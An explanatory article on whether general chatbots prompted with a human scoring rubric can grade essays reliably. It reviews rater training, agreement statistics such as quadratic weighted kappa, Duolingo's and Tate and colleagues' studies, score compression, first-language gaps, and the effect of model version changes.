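# Teaching general chatbots a human scoring rubric by prompt, and what happens when the model version changes

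## Rubrics, trained raters and chatbots told to score

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to score written work that would otherwise need a human reader. Testing companies have used such systems for decades. According to *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, a study of ChatGPT as a scorer of school essays, developers typically had to train the older programs on hundreds of human-graded samples written for the assignment they would score. That makes sense for a national exam, but not for a history teacher with one class and a new essay question every month.

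General chatbots made automated essay scoring easy to start. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Given an essay, a scoring guide and a request, it will return a score for nearly any essay. A model used this way is called a model grader, or a judge in many papers. Nobody has fitted it to human scores for the assignment, so apart from its general training it has only the text of the request to go on. That text needs to be tested to see whether it can replace the training that human raters get, and whether it still works after the provider switches to a newer model.

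### What a rubric settles and what it leaves open

A rubric is a written description of what work must show to earn each score. UC Riverside's *AWPE Scoring Guide* (2024), written for a University of California placement exam, has six levels. A few words from each give the flavour:

| Score | From the description of a paper at that level |
|---|---|
| 6 | "commands attention by engaging the material in an insightful and mature manner" |
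| 5 | "clearly thoughtful and competent" |
| 4 | "satisfactory, though uneven in its delivery" |
| 3 | "will benefit from additional instruction in reading, logic, and sentence construction" |
| 2 | "basic in nature and often presents unclear logic or coherence throughout" |
| 1 | "a pervasive struggle with word choice and coherence at the sentence level" |

This is holistic scoring, in which the reader gives the whole piece of work one score. Readers score a paper by its "dominant characteristics", so good evidence can make up for some clumsy sentences, but the guide has no formula for how much.

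Analytic scoring gives a separate score for each criterion. *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (Kim and Jo, 2024) uses a rubric for seventh-graders' stories that scores ideas, organization, style and conventions from 0 to 3 points each. A story gets a 3 for ideas if they are "clearly focused on the topic", a 2 if they are "somewhat focused" and a 1 if they are "minimally focused". Separate scores can show a student that the ideas are fine and the punctuation isn't, which a single score can't do. However, analytic scoring requires more judgments per paper, and those judgments may not really be separate.

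Much of the difference between neighbouring levels in the story rubric is a change of adverb. The placement guide defines some of its levels partly by comparison. A 5 paper is not "as accomplished or elaborated upon as a 6 paper", and a 4 paper is "less developed and accomplished than a 5 paper". These descriptions work well for a reader who already knows what a 6 looks like, but a newcomer learns very little from them about where a 4 ends and a 5 begins.

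### How human raters learn the scale

Testing organisations therefore train their raters as well as giving them a rubric. ETS (2010), the American testing organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, wrote in a piece on scoring that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient". Raters also need training in the procedures for the particular test or question.

Training starts from anchor papers, which are real responses with scores that several experts have agreed on. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) calls them exemplars and recommends a set that covers every score level, different ways of reaching the same level, and awkward cases such as off-topic answers. Trainees study the anchors alongside the rubric to work out why each received its score. They then all score the same practice papers, compare results and discuss the papers they disagreed on.

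For one set of history essays in *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, rater training took three hours. The 18 raters were teachers or graduate students. Two of them scored each essay from 1 to 6, and a third stepped in when the two scores differed by more than a point. The project that collected the essays reported identical scores for 51% of them and scores within one point for 92%. Even with training and a shared rubric, the raters disagreed about nearly half of the essays, usually by a point.

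ETS recommends that raters take a qualifying test before live scoring, in which they must match experts' scores at a preset level of accuracy. Programs commonly allow a second attempt and may retrain or dismiss raters who fail. Supervisors monitor those who pass by mixing pre-scored papers into the queue (about every 20th response in one ETS case study) and re-scoring some of each rater's work.

Rater drift, a gradual change in the unspoken standards that raters apply, is the slowest problem to appear. Wendler, Glazer and Cline explain in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (2019) that repeated calibration helps control it. To detect it, scoring staff have old responses scored again. In the ETS case study, they drew 2,000 responses from the previous three years, with at least 25 at every score level, and mixed them unmarked into the current batch. If responses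 that had originally earned a 2 now averaged above 2.25 or below 1.75, staff investigated.

An anchor set is a fixed collection of work, usually with human scores, that someone re-scores to check or correct a grader. The grader does not have to be a person.

### The parts of a scoring prompt

A full scoring prompt packs a good deal of this training into text. The sample wording below is invented, but typical.

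| Part | Sample wording or content | Nearest thing in human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced rater of first-year university essays. | Hiring raters with the right background |
| Task | Read the essay below and give it one score from 1 to 6. | Instructions for the session |
| Rubric | All six level descriptions, pasted in full | The same rubric |
| Scored examples | A few complete essays, each with the score that human raters gave it | Anchor papers |
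| Advice on overall judgment | Weigh the paper as a whole. Do not take off a point for each error. | The trainer's guidance |
| Output format | Write two sentences of explanation, then the score as a whole number. | The score sheet |

The assignment and the essay itself come after that.

Real prompts often leave parts out. In *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* the researchers told ChatGPT to act as a secondary school teacher and score essays from 1 to 6, but they included the criteria for only the top score, so the model had no description of the other five levels. They also gave no scored examples, an arrangement called zero-shot (with examples, it is called few-shot).

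In their scoring prompt, Kim and Jo named one criterion, included the description of each level, and asked for an explanation followed by a score in a fixed format. They did not assign the model a role. A fuller version of the prompt added scored examples. Putting the explanation first may affect the score, because a language model writes from left to right and predicts the score from text that already includes the explanation.

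The right-hand column of the table has no entries for quality control. A prompt contains no qualifying test, no pre-scored papers hidden in the queue and no check for drift. Someone has to add these separately, and a teacher who pastes a rubric into a chat window has not done so.

The word "training" is also misleading here because a prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that developers adjusted during training and that determine how the model responds to any input. Changing them takes fine-tuning, which is further training on scored work, and Kim and Jo consider that impractical for schools with many different assignments and rubrics. A human rater leaves a three-hour session with a changed sense of the scale and applies it to later essays. The model needs the rubric in its input for every essay, and its weights determine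 how it interprets a phrase like "somewhat focused".

That arrangement is an advantage within one model version, since the weights don't change between the first essay and the two-hundredth. It becomes a liability when the version changes, because the new weights can produce different scores from the same prompt. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warns developers that "prompting behavior between snapshots is subject to change". Changing the model without retesting the prompt is roughly like letting a new rater start work on the strength of the previous rater's qualifying test, which no exam board would allow.

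### Snapshots, aliases and temperature

A snapshot is a dated model version that a provider offers under a fixed name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a different version later.

An undated model name can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. Among Anthropic's Claude models, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. But from the 4.6 generation onward, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names without a date are fixed snapshots too. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant, but the software around them, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Providers also eventually retire snapshots,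 so pinning one only delays its replacement.

Sampling temperature is a separate source of variation, even when the model has not changed. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the software then draws one. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two candidates to the power 1/T, so a lower temperature favors the likelier candidate more strongly. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives an essay a 4 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the 4 comes up 98% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely candidate.

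Researchers choose different temperatures. Kim and Jo used 0, and the ChatGPT study tried 0.1 and 1.0. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of twelve model graders, used 0.7 for the main scoring runs. A low temperature makes scores more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If trained raters would have given the essay above a 3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the rate of wrong scores from 60% to 98%.

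### Measuring whether scores follow the rubric

Rubric adherence is how closely a grader's scores match those of trained human raters using the same rubric, in level, order and spread. A grader can match the raters on one of these but not another.

Severity is a grader's tendency to score lower than a reference, usually human scores. The opposite is leniency. The simplest estimate of severity is the average difference between the grader's scores and the reference scores on the same work. Specialists often prefer the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity and each essay's quality together.

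Score compression means that a grader uses too little of the scale, so weak work scores too high and strong work too low. The average can still look perfect, so you have to look at the whole distribution to detect it. The GPT models in the ChatGPT study, for instance, gave fewer 1s and 6s than the human raters did.

Halo occurs when a grader gives several scores and one overall impression influences scores that should be separate. People who organise an essay well often punctuate well too, so scores for different criteria should correlate somewhat. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation beyond what real differences in ability explain. ETS also describes halo between answers, where a rater's opinion of one answer affects the score for the same test taker's next answer. Scoring systems can reduce this by limiting how many of one test taker's answers go to the same rater.

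Most studies first report agreement statistics, which compare two sets of scores. Exact agreement is the share of pieces that get the same score from both graders. Agreement within one point is the share where the scores differ by one point or less. Both are easy to misread because, as ETS cautions, they depend heavily on the number of score levels and on how the scores cluster. On a scale from 0 to 2, for example, two graders differ by more than a point only when one gives a 0 and the other gives a 2.

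Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such relationship. Adding the same number to every score in one set, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual headline figure in essay scoring. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements most:

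QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E), with w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

The sums run over every pair of a human score i and a model score j on a scale with k levels. O is the share of essays that received that pair of scores. E is the share expected if both graders kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. The weight w is zero when the scores match and grows with the square of the gap. Since (k − 1)² appears in both sums, it cancels, and QWK equals one minus the ratio of the average squared gap observed to the average squared gap expected by chance.

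If human raters score four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model grader scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, every gap is one point, so the observed average squared gap is 1. The average squared gap expected by chance comes from pairing each of the four human scores with each of the four model scores. The sixteen squared gaps add up to 56, so their average is 3.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

The same scores give a correlation of 1.00, agreement within one point of 100% and exact agreement of 0%. The grader ranks and spaces the essays exactly as the human raters do, but gives none of them the same score. On the verbal scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, which is used in the ChatGPT study, a kappa of 0.71 counts as "substantial" agreement.

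It helps to set two other imaginary graders beside this one:

| Grader | Scores (humans: 2, 3, 4, 5) | Average difference | Correlation | Exact | Within one point | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Compressed | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.89 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Out of order | 3, 2, 5, 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

Agreement within one point does not distinguish the three graders. The severe grader has the highest QWK, which is fair for some purposes, because adding one point to each of its scores corrects them all and no such correction exists for the other two. But if the pass mark is 4 and nobody applies the correction, the severe grader is the only one that gets a pass or fail decision wrong, because it fails the essay that the human raters gave a 4. Which grader is best depends on what the scores are for. ETS recommends using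 several measures where possible and declines to set a universal threshold for any of them.

Kappa also depends on how disagreements are weighted. If the penalty grows in proportion to the gap between scores instead of its square, the severe grader's kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.33. With no weighting, so that every disagreement counts the same, it is −0.23, which is worse than chance. Studies don't all use the same weights (the ChatGPT study used ordinal weights), so a "weighted kappa" from one paper may not be comparable with a QWK from another.

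Each of these figures also needs to be compared with the agreement between human raters. When human raters agree poorly with each other, a model's measured agreement with them drops too, however good the model is. In the ETS case study with the yearly drift check, monthly QWK between trained raters ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, so a model grader on that test could hardly be expected to reach 0.95 against a single rater.

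The severe grader could also be a new version of the same model. Last month's version gave the four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, matching the human raters, and this month's gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the same prompt. The version shift is the change in scores when one model version replaces another while the prompt and the work stay the same. Here, every score drops by a full point, but the correlation with the human scores stays at 1.00. Real models can also differ widely in severity while having similar correlations with human scores. In Sunkavalli's audit of twelve models on practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, all the correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but severity differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

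## Duolingo's test of scored examples with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Early evidence that scored examples matter came from Duolingo, a language-learning company that also runs an English test. Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues (*Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4*, 2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate essays from that test, with and without scored examples. They also tried giving the models a detailed rubric and asking them for reasons.

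Little other research was available at the time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, found 65 studies comparing language models with human essay raters, only three of them from 2023. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, later based prompts on Duolingo's. Scored examples are still used in prompts. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes grading with Claude Fable 5.1, where every request includes two example essays with scores and reasons.

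### The essays and their human ratings

The Duolingo English Test gives people a short written prompt, drawn from a bank of about 700, and five minutes to respond. Its rubric uses the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), from A1 (beginner) through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 (most proficient). Two more categories cover responses that can't be scored, either because they are nearly empty or because they are off topic or nonsense.

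Most test takers are around B1 or B2, so a random sample would have contained very few A1 or C2 essays. Yancey and colleagues therefore started from 10,000 responses by speakers of seven first languages, estimated each response's level with a simple classifier, and drew equal numbers for every combination of language, gender and estimated level. This only partly corrected the imbalance, as human raters still gave about 53% of the essays a B1 or B2 and about 12% an A1 or C2.

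Two assessment researchers first rated 676 essays, including 180 that both rated, to develop a set of scored examples. Two new raters then received the rubric, the examples, training from one of the researchers, and feedback when their ratings drifted. They rated another 1,961 essays. On the 389 that both rated, their QWK was 0.87, which is high for essay scoring.

All four authors worked for Duolingo, which supplied the essays, the human ratings and the automated scorer used as the main comparison. The result does little to promote that scorer, since a general chatbot nearly matched it. Duolingo's role matters more for interpreting agreement. The people who scored the examples also set the standard for the raters, so a high QWK shows that a model followed Duolingo's reading of the CEFR levels. Raters for another test might apply those levels differently.

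### What the models received

The team put the basic instructions in the system message, the standing text a developer sends before a conversation. There they told the model that it was a rater for a high-stakes English exam, listed the eight possible ratings and asked for a rating with no explanation. They gave criteria only for the two unscorable categories, because the models had applied those labels far too often in preliminary trials without criteria. They thought it reasonable to leave the six CEFR levels undefined because GPT-4 could already reproduce CEFR descriptions verbatim.

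The examples came next, formatted as earlier exchanges, as if the model had already rated each essay correctly. The team drew them at random from the essays on which both researchers had agreed, with the same number for each of the eight categories. Context length, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one conversation, generally limited the team to two examples per category for GPT-3.5 and four for GPT-4. The team started a new conversation for each essay to be rated so that one essay couldn't influence the rating of the next.

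To compute agreement, Yancey and colleagues converted the levels to scores from 1 to 6, with 0 for both unscorable categories, and compared the models' scores with the first human rater's on 1,175 essays. They also included two other scorers for comparison. One was a classifier that used only an essay's length in characters. The other was the live test's writing-scoring program, which combined 85 measurements of features such as grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and relevance, and was trained on hundreds of thousands of responses.

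### One example per category

Without scored examples, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 beat the classifier that only counted characters. Both could generally spot unscorable responses and tended to rate better essays a little higher, but they compressed the scores, putting most essays at B1 or B2.

GPT-4 reached a QWK of 0.81 with one example per category (eight essays in all), compared with 0.84 for the purpose-built scorer. GPT-4 now used the full range of levels, although it still confused neighbouring levels more than the human raters did, especially B2. More examples did not significantly improve its results. GPT-3.5 barely improved, and it beat the length classifier only with two examples per category, the most that would fit.

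The method needs eight essays instead of hundreds of thousands, which helps explain why people copied it. Those eight came from a pool that two specialists had rated and agreed on, a check that a teacher picking examples alone doesn't have.

GPT-4's QWK of 0.81 would probably be lower on an ordinary week's essays. QWK rises when the essays are more varied and the errors stay the same size, and this sample was more varied than the test's usual intake. The paper also gives no snapshot date for either model, an omission that Yoshida later noted in early work on essay scoring. Anyone who reuses the prompt today is using it with a different model, and without that date they can't tell how different it is.

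### Detailed criteria and written reasons

The second experiment, with GPT-4 only, tested two changes to the prompt. In one, the team replaced the minimal rubric with the full one that the human raters used, which describes content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar at every level. In the other, GPT-4 had to write a rationale before its rating, so the examples needed rationales too. Both changes left less room in the prompt for examples.

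| Model and guidance | Most examples per category | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, minimal rubric | 2 | No better than essay length | Slightly better than essay length, with two per category |
| GPT-4, minimal rubric | 4 | No better than essay length | QWK 0.81 with one per category, no significant gain from more |
| GPT-4, detailed rubric | 2 | Much better than with the minimal rubric | Almost no gain over examples alone |
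| GPT-4, written rationale | 1 | Much better than without a rationale | Almost no gain over examples alone |

So a detailed rubric and a rationale each helped when there were no examples, but neither helped much once GPT-4 had one example per category.

Criteria may still be useful despite this result. GPT-4 with examples was already at 0.81, and two trained humans agreed with each other at 0.87, which left little room for improvement. The detailed rubric also came with advice to consider the overall impression and choose the best-matching description, even if the essay lacked some of that level's strengths. The experiment can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the level descriptions. The criteria also describe general qualities of writing, which come up often in a language model's training data. A rubric that lists the particular ideas a correct answer must contain can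 give the model new information. *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025) reports that for GPT-4o-mini, rubrics of that sort worked better than even many examples on two sets of content questions.

### What an example adds to a description

The full rubric describes a response's effect on the reader as "satisfactory" at B1, "good" at B2, "very good" at C1 and "excellent" at C2. Someone who knows English well can rank four essays with these words, but the rubric doesn't specify how good an essay written in five minutes must be to count as excellent. A C2 writer in a hurry may produce a paragraph that looks modest beside the polished prose in a model's training data. One real C2 response is enough to show the expected standard.

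The surprising success of the length classifier fits this explanation. It used almost no information about the quality of the writing, but it was built to predict CEFR ratings from length, so it had a fixed way to match essays to levels. GPT-4 without examples could analyze writing in far more depth, but it hadn't been shown how Duolingo's raters used the scale.

Asking for a rationale helped a good deal when there were no examples, even though a rationale adds no outside information about where the levels lie. Some of the bunching at B1 and B2 must therefore have come from GPT-4 failing to use information it already had. Examples may fix that as well as showing where the levels lie, and the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

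The basic finding has held up on newer models. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, gave GPT-5.1 a full rubric for American school essays and got a QWK of 0.57, which rose to 0.72 with two examples per score level. Of the 26 essays that humans had scored 5, the model gave a 5 to 2 without examples and 8 with them, so the examples reduced the compression at the top but did not eliminate it. On the same collection of essays, Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 18 current open-weight models with a rubric and no examples, and 97% of the scores were a 2, 3 or 4. The best of these models reached a QWK of 0.60. Predicting scores from essay length alone, matched to the scale with 100 human-scored essays, reached 0.69. The best proprietary model in the study, Claude Fable 5.1, got 0.75, but on only 50 essays.

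Rangel and Davalos also used the 100 human-scored essays to redraw the boundaries between score levels without changing the prompt, which raised the average of the three best models only to 0.62. If examples in the prompt only showed where the levels lie, redrawing the boundaries should work about as well. The gap suggests that examples also convey what a particular group of raters rewards, including length, though the evidence is weak because it comes from two studies with different models. That would make the choice of examples important, and Yoshida found that their order can matter too. A shorter rubric may be enough, since Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, found that three of four models scored about as accurately with a simplified version.

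According to Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025), the test's writing scorer still uses measured linguistic features, and its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.85. Duolingo did not switch to a prompted chatbot to score its essays.

### Agreement by first language

In the third experiment, Yancey and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings on 2,457 essays, split roughly equally by gender and first language. GPT-4 was lenient by about 0.15 of a CEFR level, and this did not vary significantly with gender or first language. Agreement with the human ratings did not differ by gender, but it ranged across first languages from a QWK of 0.66 for Telugu speakers to 0.89 for Spanish speakers.

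Part of that gap comes from the mix of essays. Human ratings were less spread out for Telugu speakers, with a standard deviation of 1.04 levels, than for Arabic speakers, at 1.56. If a grader matched the humans' average and spread in both groups, with an average squared error of 0.5 in each, its QWK would be 0.77 for the Telugu speakers and 0.90 for the Arabic speakers, even though it was equally accurate for both. QWK measures error relative to the squared difference expected by chance, which is twice the square of the standard deviation, or 2.16 for the Telugu speakers and 4.87 for the Arabic speakers. The groups with less spread also had more essays at levels such as B2, where GPT-4 did worst whatever the writer's first language.

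Yancey and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the essays so that every language had the same mix of human ratings. Agreement remained lower for speakers of Mandarin, Telugu and Bengali than for speakers of Spanish. No group got systematically lower scores, but an individual Telugu speaker's score was more likely to be too high or too low.

The team could not tell whether GPT-4 or the human ratings were at fault. Essays by speakers of some languages may be harder for anyone to rate, in which case two humans would also disagree more about them. Checking this would require many essays from speakers of each language, each rated by two people. The new raters had 389 essays in common, which is only about 55 per language if they were evenly spread.

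Later studies have found other differences by language background without removing that doubt. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o a rubric and three scored examples. They found little gender bias but larger scoring errors for non-native writers whom the model could identify as non-native. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a model fine-tuned on scored essays and found that it marked some language groups more severely than others. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, the model scored those by speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. But the public data record only three broad bands, so the higher-scoring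 essays may have been better.

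## ChatGPT's holistic scores for 1,786 school essays

Duolingo's researchers had a pool of expert-rated essays for their prompts, but a teacher usually has a rubric, new essays to score and little time. Tamara Tate and seven colleagues studied something close to the teacher's situation in *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (2024). They mostly used GPT-3.5, because it ran the free version of ChatGPT, and compared its scores with those that trained raters had already given the same essays.

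The scores come from models that a teacher would be unlikely to use today. The study is still useful because it shows how easily people can misread agreement figures, and because the model changed during the research.

### A description of the top score

For the first set of essays, Tate and colleagues gave the model a description of about a hundred words for the top score, a 6, which required, among other things, a compelling and accurate argument, evidence from several sources, a refuted counterclaim and few errors. They told the model to treat the steps between scores as equal, so it had to infer the other five levels from the description of a 6. The human raters had studied anchor papers for all six levels during their three hours of training.

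The printed prompt also omits the assignment and the historical sources that the students had read, though it asks whether an essay meets all the requirements of the assignment. It asks for scores for several essays in one request, so one essay could influence the score of the next. Duolingo's team had taken care to prevent this. These shortcuts make the test harder for the model, but they are realistic, since a teacher with 150 essays would probably paste them in batches too.

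### Three collections of essays

The 1,786 essays came from three earlier projects:

- The first collection had 493 history essays from largely Latino schools in Southern California. Students read several sources in one class period and wrote an argument about causes in the next.
- The second had 344 essays interpreting literature, from a study of writing instruction in urban schools. Raters from the National Writing Project, a network for writing teachers, scored them with the network's own rubric.
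- The third had 949 essays drawn at random from PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12.

Each essay's human score was the average of two or more raters' scores in the first two collections and a single score in the third.

The paper is also inconsistent about which rubric the model received for the PERSUADE essays. According to the methods section, the prompt used the same rubric as the human raters, which came from the SAT, an American college admission test. But the appendix prints the literature prompt a second time instead. Either the appendix contains a copying error, or the model scored more than half of the essays with the wrong rubric.

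### Scoring the same 30 essays again

Before the main comparison, the team had the March 23, 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score 30 history essays three times each at two temperatures.

| Graders compared | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters with each other | 43% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 with itself, temperature 0.1 | 81% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 with itself, temperature 1.0 | 82% | 0.80 |
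| GPT-3.5 with itself, temperature 0.1 | 59% | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 with itself, temperature 1.0 | 66% | 0.73 |

GPT-4 agreed with itself more than the humans agreed with each other. GPT-3.5 did so on exact agreement but not on weighted kappa.

This comparison favors the models because the human scores came from two different people, while three runs of GPT-4 are more like one person scoring the same essay three times. A fairer test would have had each human rater score the essays again. Consistency alone is also weak evidence of good scoring, since a grader who gave every essay a 3 would be perfectly consistent.

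Oddly, GPT-3.5 was slightly less consistent at a temperature of 0.1 than at 1.0, but with only 30 essays, that could easily be chance. The printed prompts contain the sentence "Set temperature to .1", but asking for a temperature in a prompt doesn't change the model's actual temperature setting. Developers can change it through an API (a programming interface), which Tate and colleagues write was available only for GPT-3.5. If they ran GPT-4 in the ordinary chat window, its two rows may show the same condition twice.

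### Close averages, different scores

For the full collections, GPT-3.5 scored each essay once. The last row compares human raters with each other on the history essays.

| Essays | Human mean | Model mean | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3.16 | 3.44 | 0.52 | 20% | 76% |
| Literature | 2.69 | 2.71 | 0.23 | 19% | 83% |
| PERSUADE | 3.38 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 42% | 89% |
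| History, human raters | – | – | 0.79 | 49% | 74% |

On the literature essays, the model's average score was almost identical to the human average, but agreement on individual essays was by far the worst. Unweighted kappa was 0.01, so the model matched the human score about as often as expected by chance. The model's most common score was 2 and it gave hardly any 1s, while the human scores peaked at around 3. The averages were close because scores that were too high offset scores that were too low. This is fine for anyone who only wants the class average, but an individual student's score could still be wrong.

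Even the averages may not be reliable. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, concluded from the study that ChatGPT could already reliably give the average essay score for a school or for all of California. On the history essays, though, the model's average was too high by a statistically significant 0.28 points. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did much worse on essays from PERSUADE. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) gave it the same scoring guide that the human raters had used. It averaged 2.8 on 13,121 essays, while the humans averaged 3.7, according to The Hechinger Report. GPT-3.5 had come within 0.02 points of the human average with a less detailed prompt, but that now seems more likely to have been luck than good calibration.

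### How "within one point" flatters a model

Agreement within one point was between 76% and 89%. Tate and colleagues wrote that the model did better than the humans on this measure and suggested that this was because it avoided 1s and 6s.

Avoiding the ends of the scale makes it easier to score within one point of a human. A score of 3 is within one point of three human scores (2, 3 and 4), while a score of 1 is within one point of only two (1 and 2). Humans also give most essays middling scores. In the sample of 1,000 similar essays that Rangel and Davalos used, humans gave 849 a 2, 3 or 4. A grader that gave every essay a 3 would therefore be within one point 85% of the time, with a kappa of zero. The 18 open-weight models in that study were within one point between 82% and 95% of the time.

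But this can't fully explain the results for the history essays, the only collection with a human comparison. The model's scores there had a standard deviation of 1.27 points, against 1.25 for the human averages, so the two sets of scores were spread about equally. Compression is much clearer in the PERSUADE essays, where the standard deviations were 0.94 for the model and 1.20 for the human scores.

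The human figure of 74% for agreement within one point is also doubtful. It is far below the 92% that the original project reported for 1,104 essays, and whole-number scores on a six-point scale can't produce both 74% and the 96.6% weighted agreement in the same row of the results table. Weighted agreement gives partial credit for near misses. With the weights used here, a pair of scores one point apart earns 14/15 of full credit, and a pair two points apart earns 12/15. If 49% of the pairs matched, 25% were one point apart and 26% were further apart, weighted agreement would be at most about 93%. If 92% is closer to the truth, the humans beat the model on this measure too.

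Score compression can persist in later models. *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o an example essay for every score and the percentage of essays that received each one. The stated share for a 6 was 0.61%, or about 30 of the roughly 5,200 essays. GPT-4o gave no 6s, and it gave more 3s and 4s than the human raters did.

### English learners

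Tate and colleagues also checked whether the scores were equally good for students whose schools classify them as English learners. The literature collection had only five English learners, so they compared English learners with other students in the other two collections.

| Comparison | Weighted kappa, English learners | Weighted kappa, other students |
|---|---|---|
| History, human raters with each other | 0.81 | 0.82 |
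| History, GPT-3.5 with humans | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| PERSUADE, GPT-3.5 with humans | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The model's average score for English learners was slightly above the human average, by 0.15 points in the history collection and 0.08 in PERSUADE. The gap for English learners is in how well the model agreed with human scores on individual essays, much like the gap for Telugu speakers in Duolingo's study.

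As in that study, a narrower spread of human scores may be part of the reason. It probably accounts for the PERSUADE gap, because the model matched the human score exactly for 49% of English learners there and 41% of other students. It explains the gap in the history essays less well, because the human raters scored the same narrower range of essays and their kappa hardly fell for English learners. However, that comparison includes only 65 English learners, and the difference between 0.40 and 0.51 is about the size of the standard error.

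During peer review, in March 2024, the team ran GPT-4 on all three collections combined. Weighted kappa rose from 0.52 with GPT-3.5 to 0.58 with GPT-4 for students who were not English learners, but only from 0.36 to 0.37 for English learners. Scoring therefore improved mainly for the students whom GPT-3.5 had already scored more accurately, a difference that overall agreement alone would not show.

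Tate and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear harm" to English learners. That is reasonable if harm means systematically lower scores, but harder to defend if it also includes less reliable scores. Tate and colleagues themselves advise against high-stakes use, especially when English learners are among the students. Burleigh and colleagues later found no meaningful difference between GPT-4o's average scores for English learners and for other students, but comparing averages can't show whether individual scores were equally accurate.

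### A later GPT-3.5 for the third collection

The team scored the PERSUADE essays after the other two collections, and by then they were using the GPT-3.5 version of June 13, 2023. They remark that "models are changed without warning or notice", and they cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 study of ChatGPT's changing behaviour. The change left their results with some important empty cells:

| Essays | Weighted kappa, earlier GPT-3.5 | Weighted kappa, June 2023 GPT-3.5 |
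|---|---|---|
| History | 0.52 | not run |
| Literature | 0.23 | not run |
| PERSUADE | not run | 0.52 |

Neither the literature essays nor the history essays provide a valid baseline for judging whether the June version scored better, because the essays, the rubrics and the human raters changed along with the model. The June version looks hugely improved when compared with the literature results, but no different when compared with the history results.

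Exact agreement rose from about 20% to 42%, but much of that difference could come from how the human scores were calculated. In the first two collections, they were averages. When two raters give a 3 and a 4, the average is 3.5, which a model that answers in whole numbers can't match. The history raters disagreed on about half of the essays.

Agreement can also change a lot with the essays, even when the model stays the same. Rangel and Davalos used one prompt and one set of models throughout, and the median QWK still ranged from 0.38 for essays on driverless cars to 0.58 for essays on car-free cities. Yang and colleagues got values from 0.46 to 0.61 using GPT-4o on six PERSUADE topics. The gap between 0.23 and 0.52 could therefore have come from the essays, the rubric, the new version or some combination, and we can't tell which from the data.

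Re-scoring the history and literature essays with the June version would have separated the effect of the model version from that of the essays. The GPT-4 check of March 2024 comes closer to such a comparison because it covers the same essays as the GPT-3.5 scores. But Tate and colleagues report only kappas for it, not averages or score distributions, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 scored more harshly or more leniently than GPT-3.5.

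### Scores for first drafts

Tate and colleagues recommend against using such scores for high-stakes decisions or in place of a teacher's evaluation. They see a use for the scores on early drafts, where instant feedback of this kind might encourage students to revise. Tate told The Hechinger Report that ChatGPT was "roughly speaking, probably as good as an average busy teacher". The study didn't test this comparison, because all of its human scores came from trained raters.

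There is a strong case against using ChatGPT for high-stakes grading. A weighted kappa of 0.52 is well below the 0.79 between human raters, and 0.23 would be hard to defend for any grade that counts.

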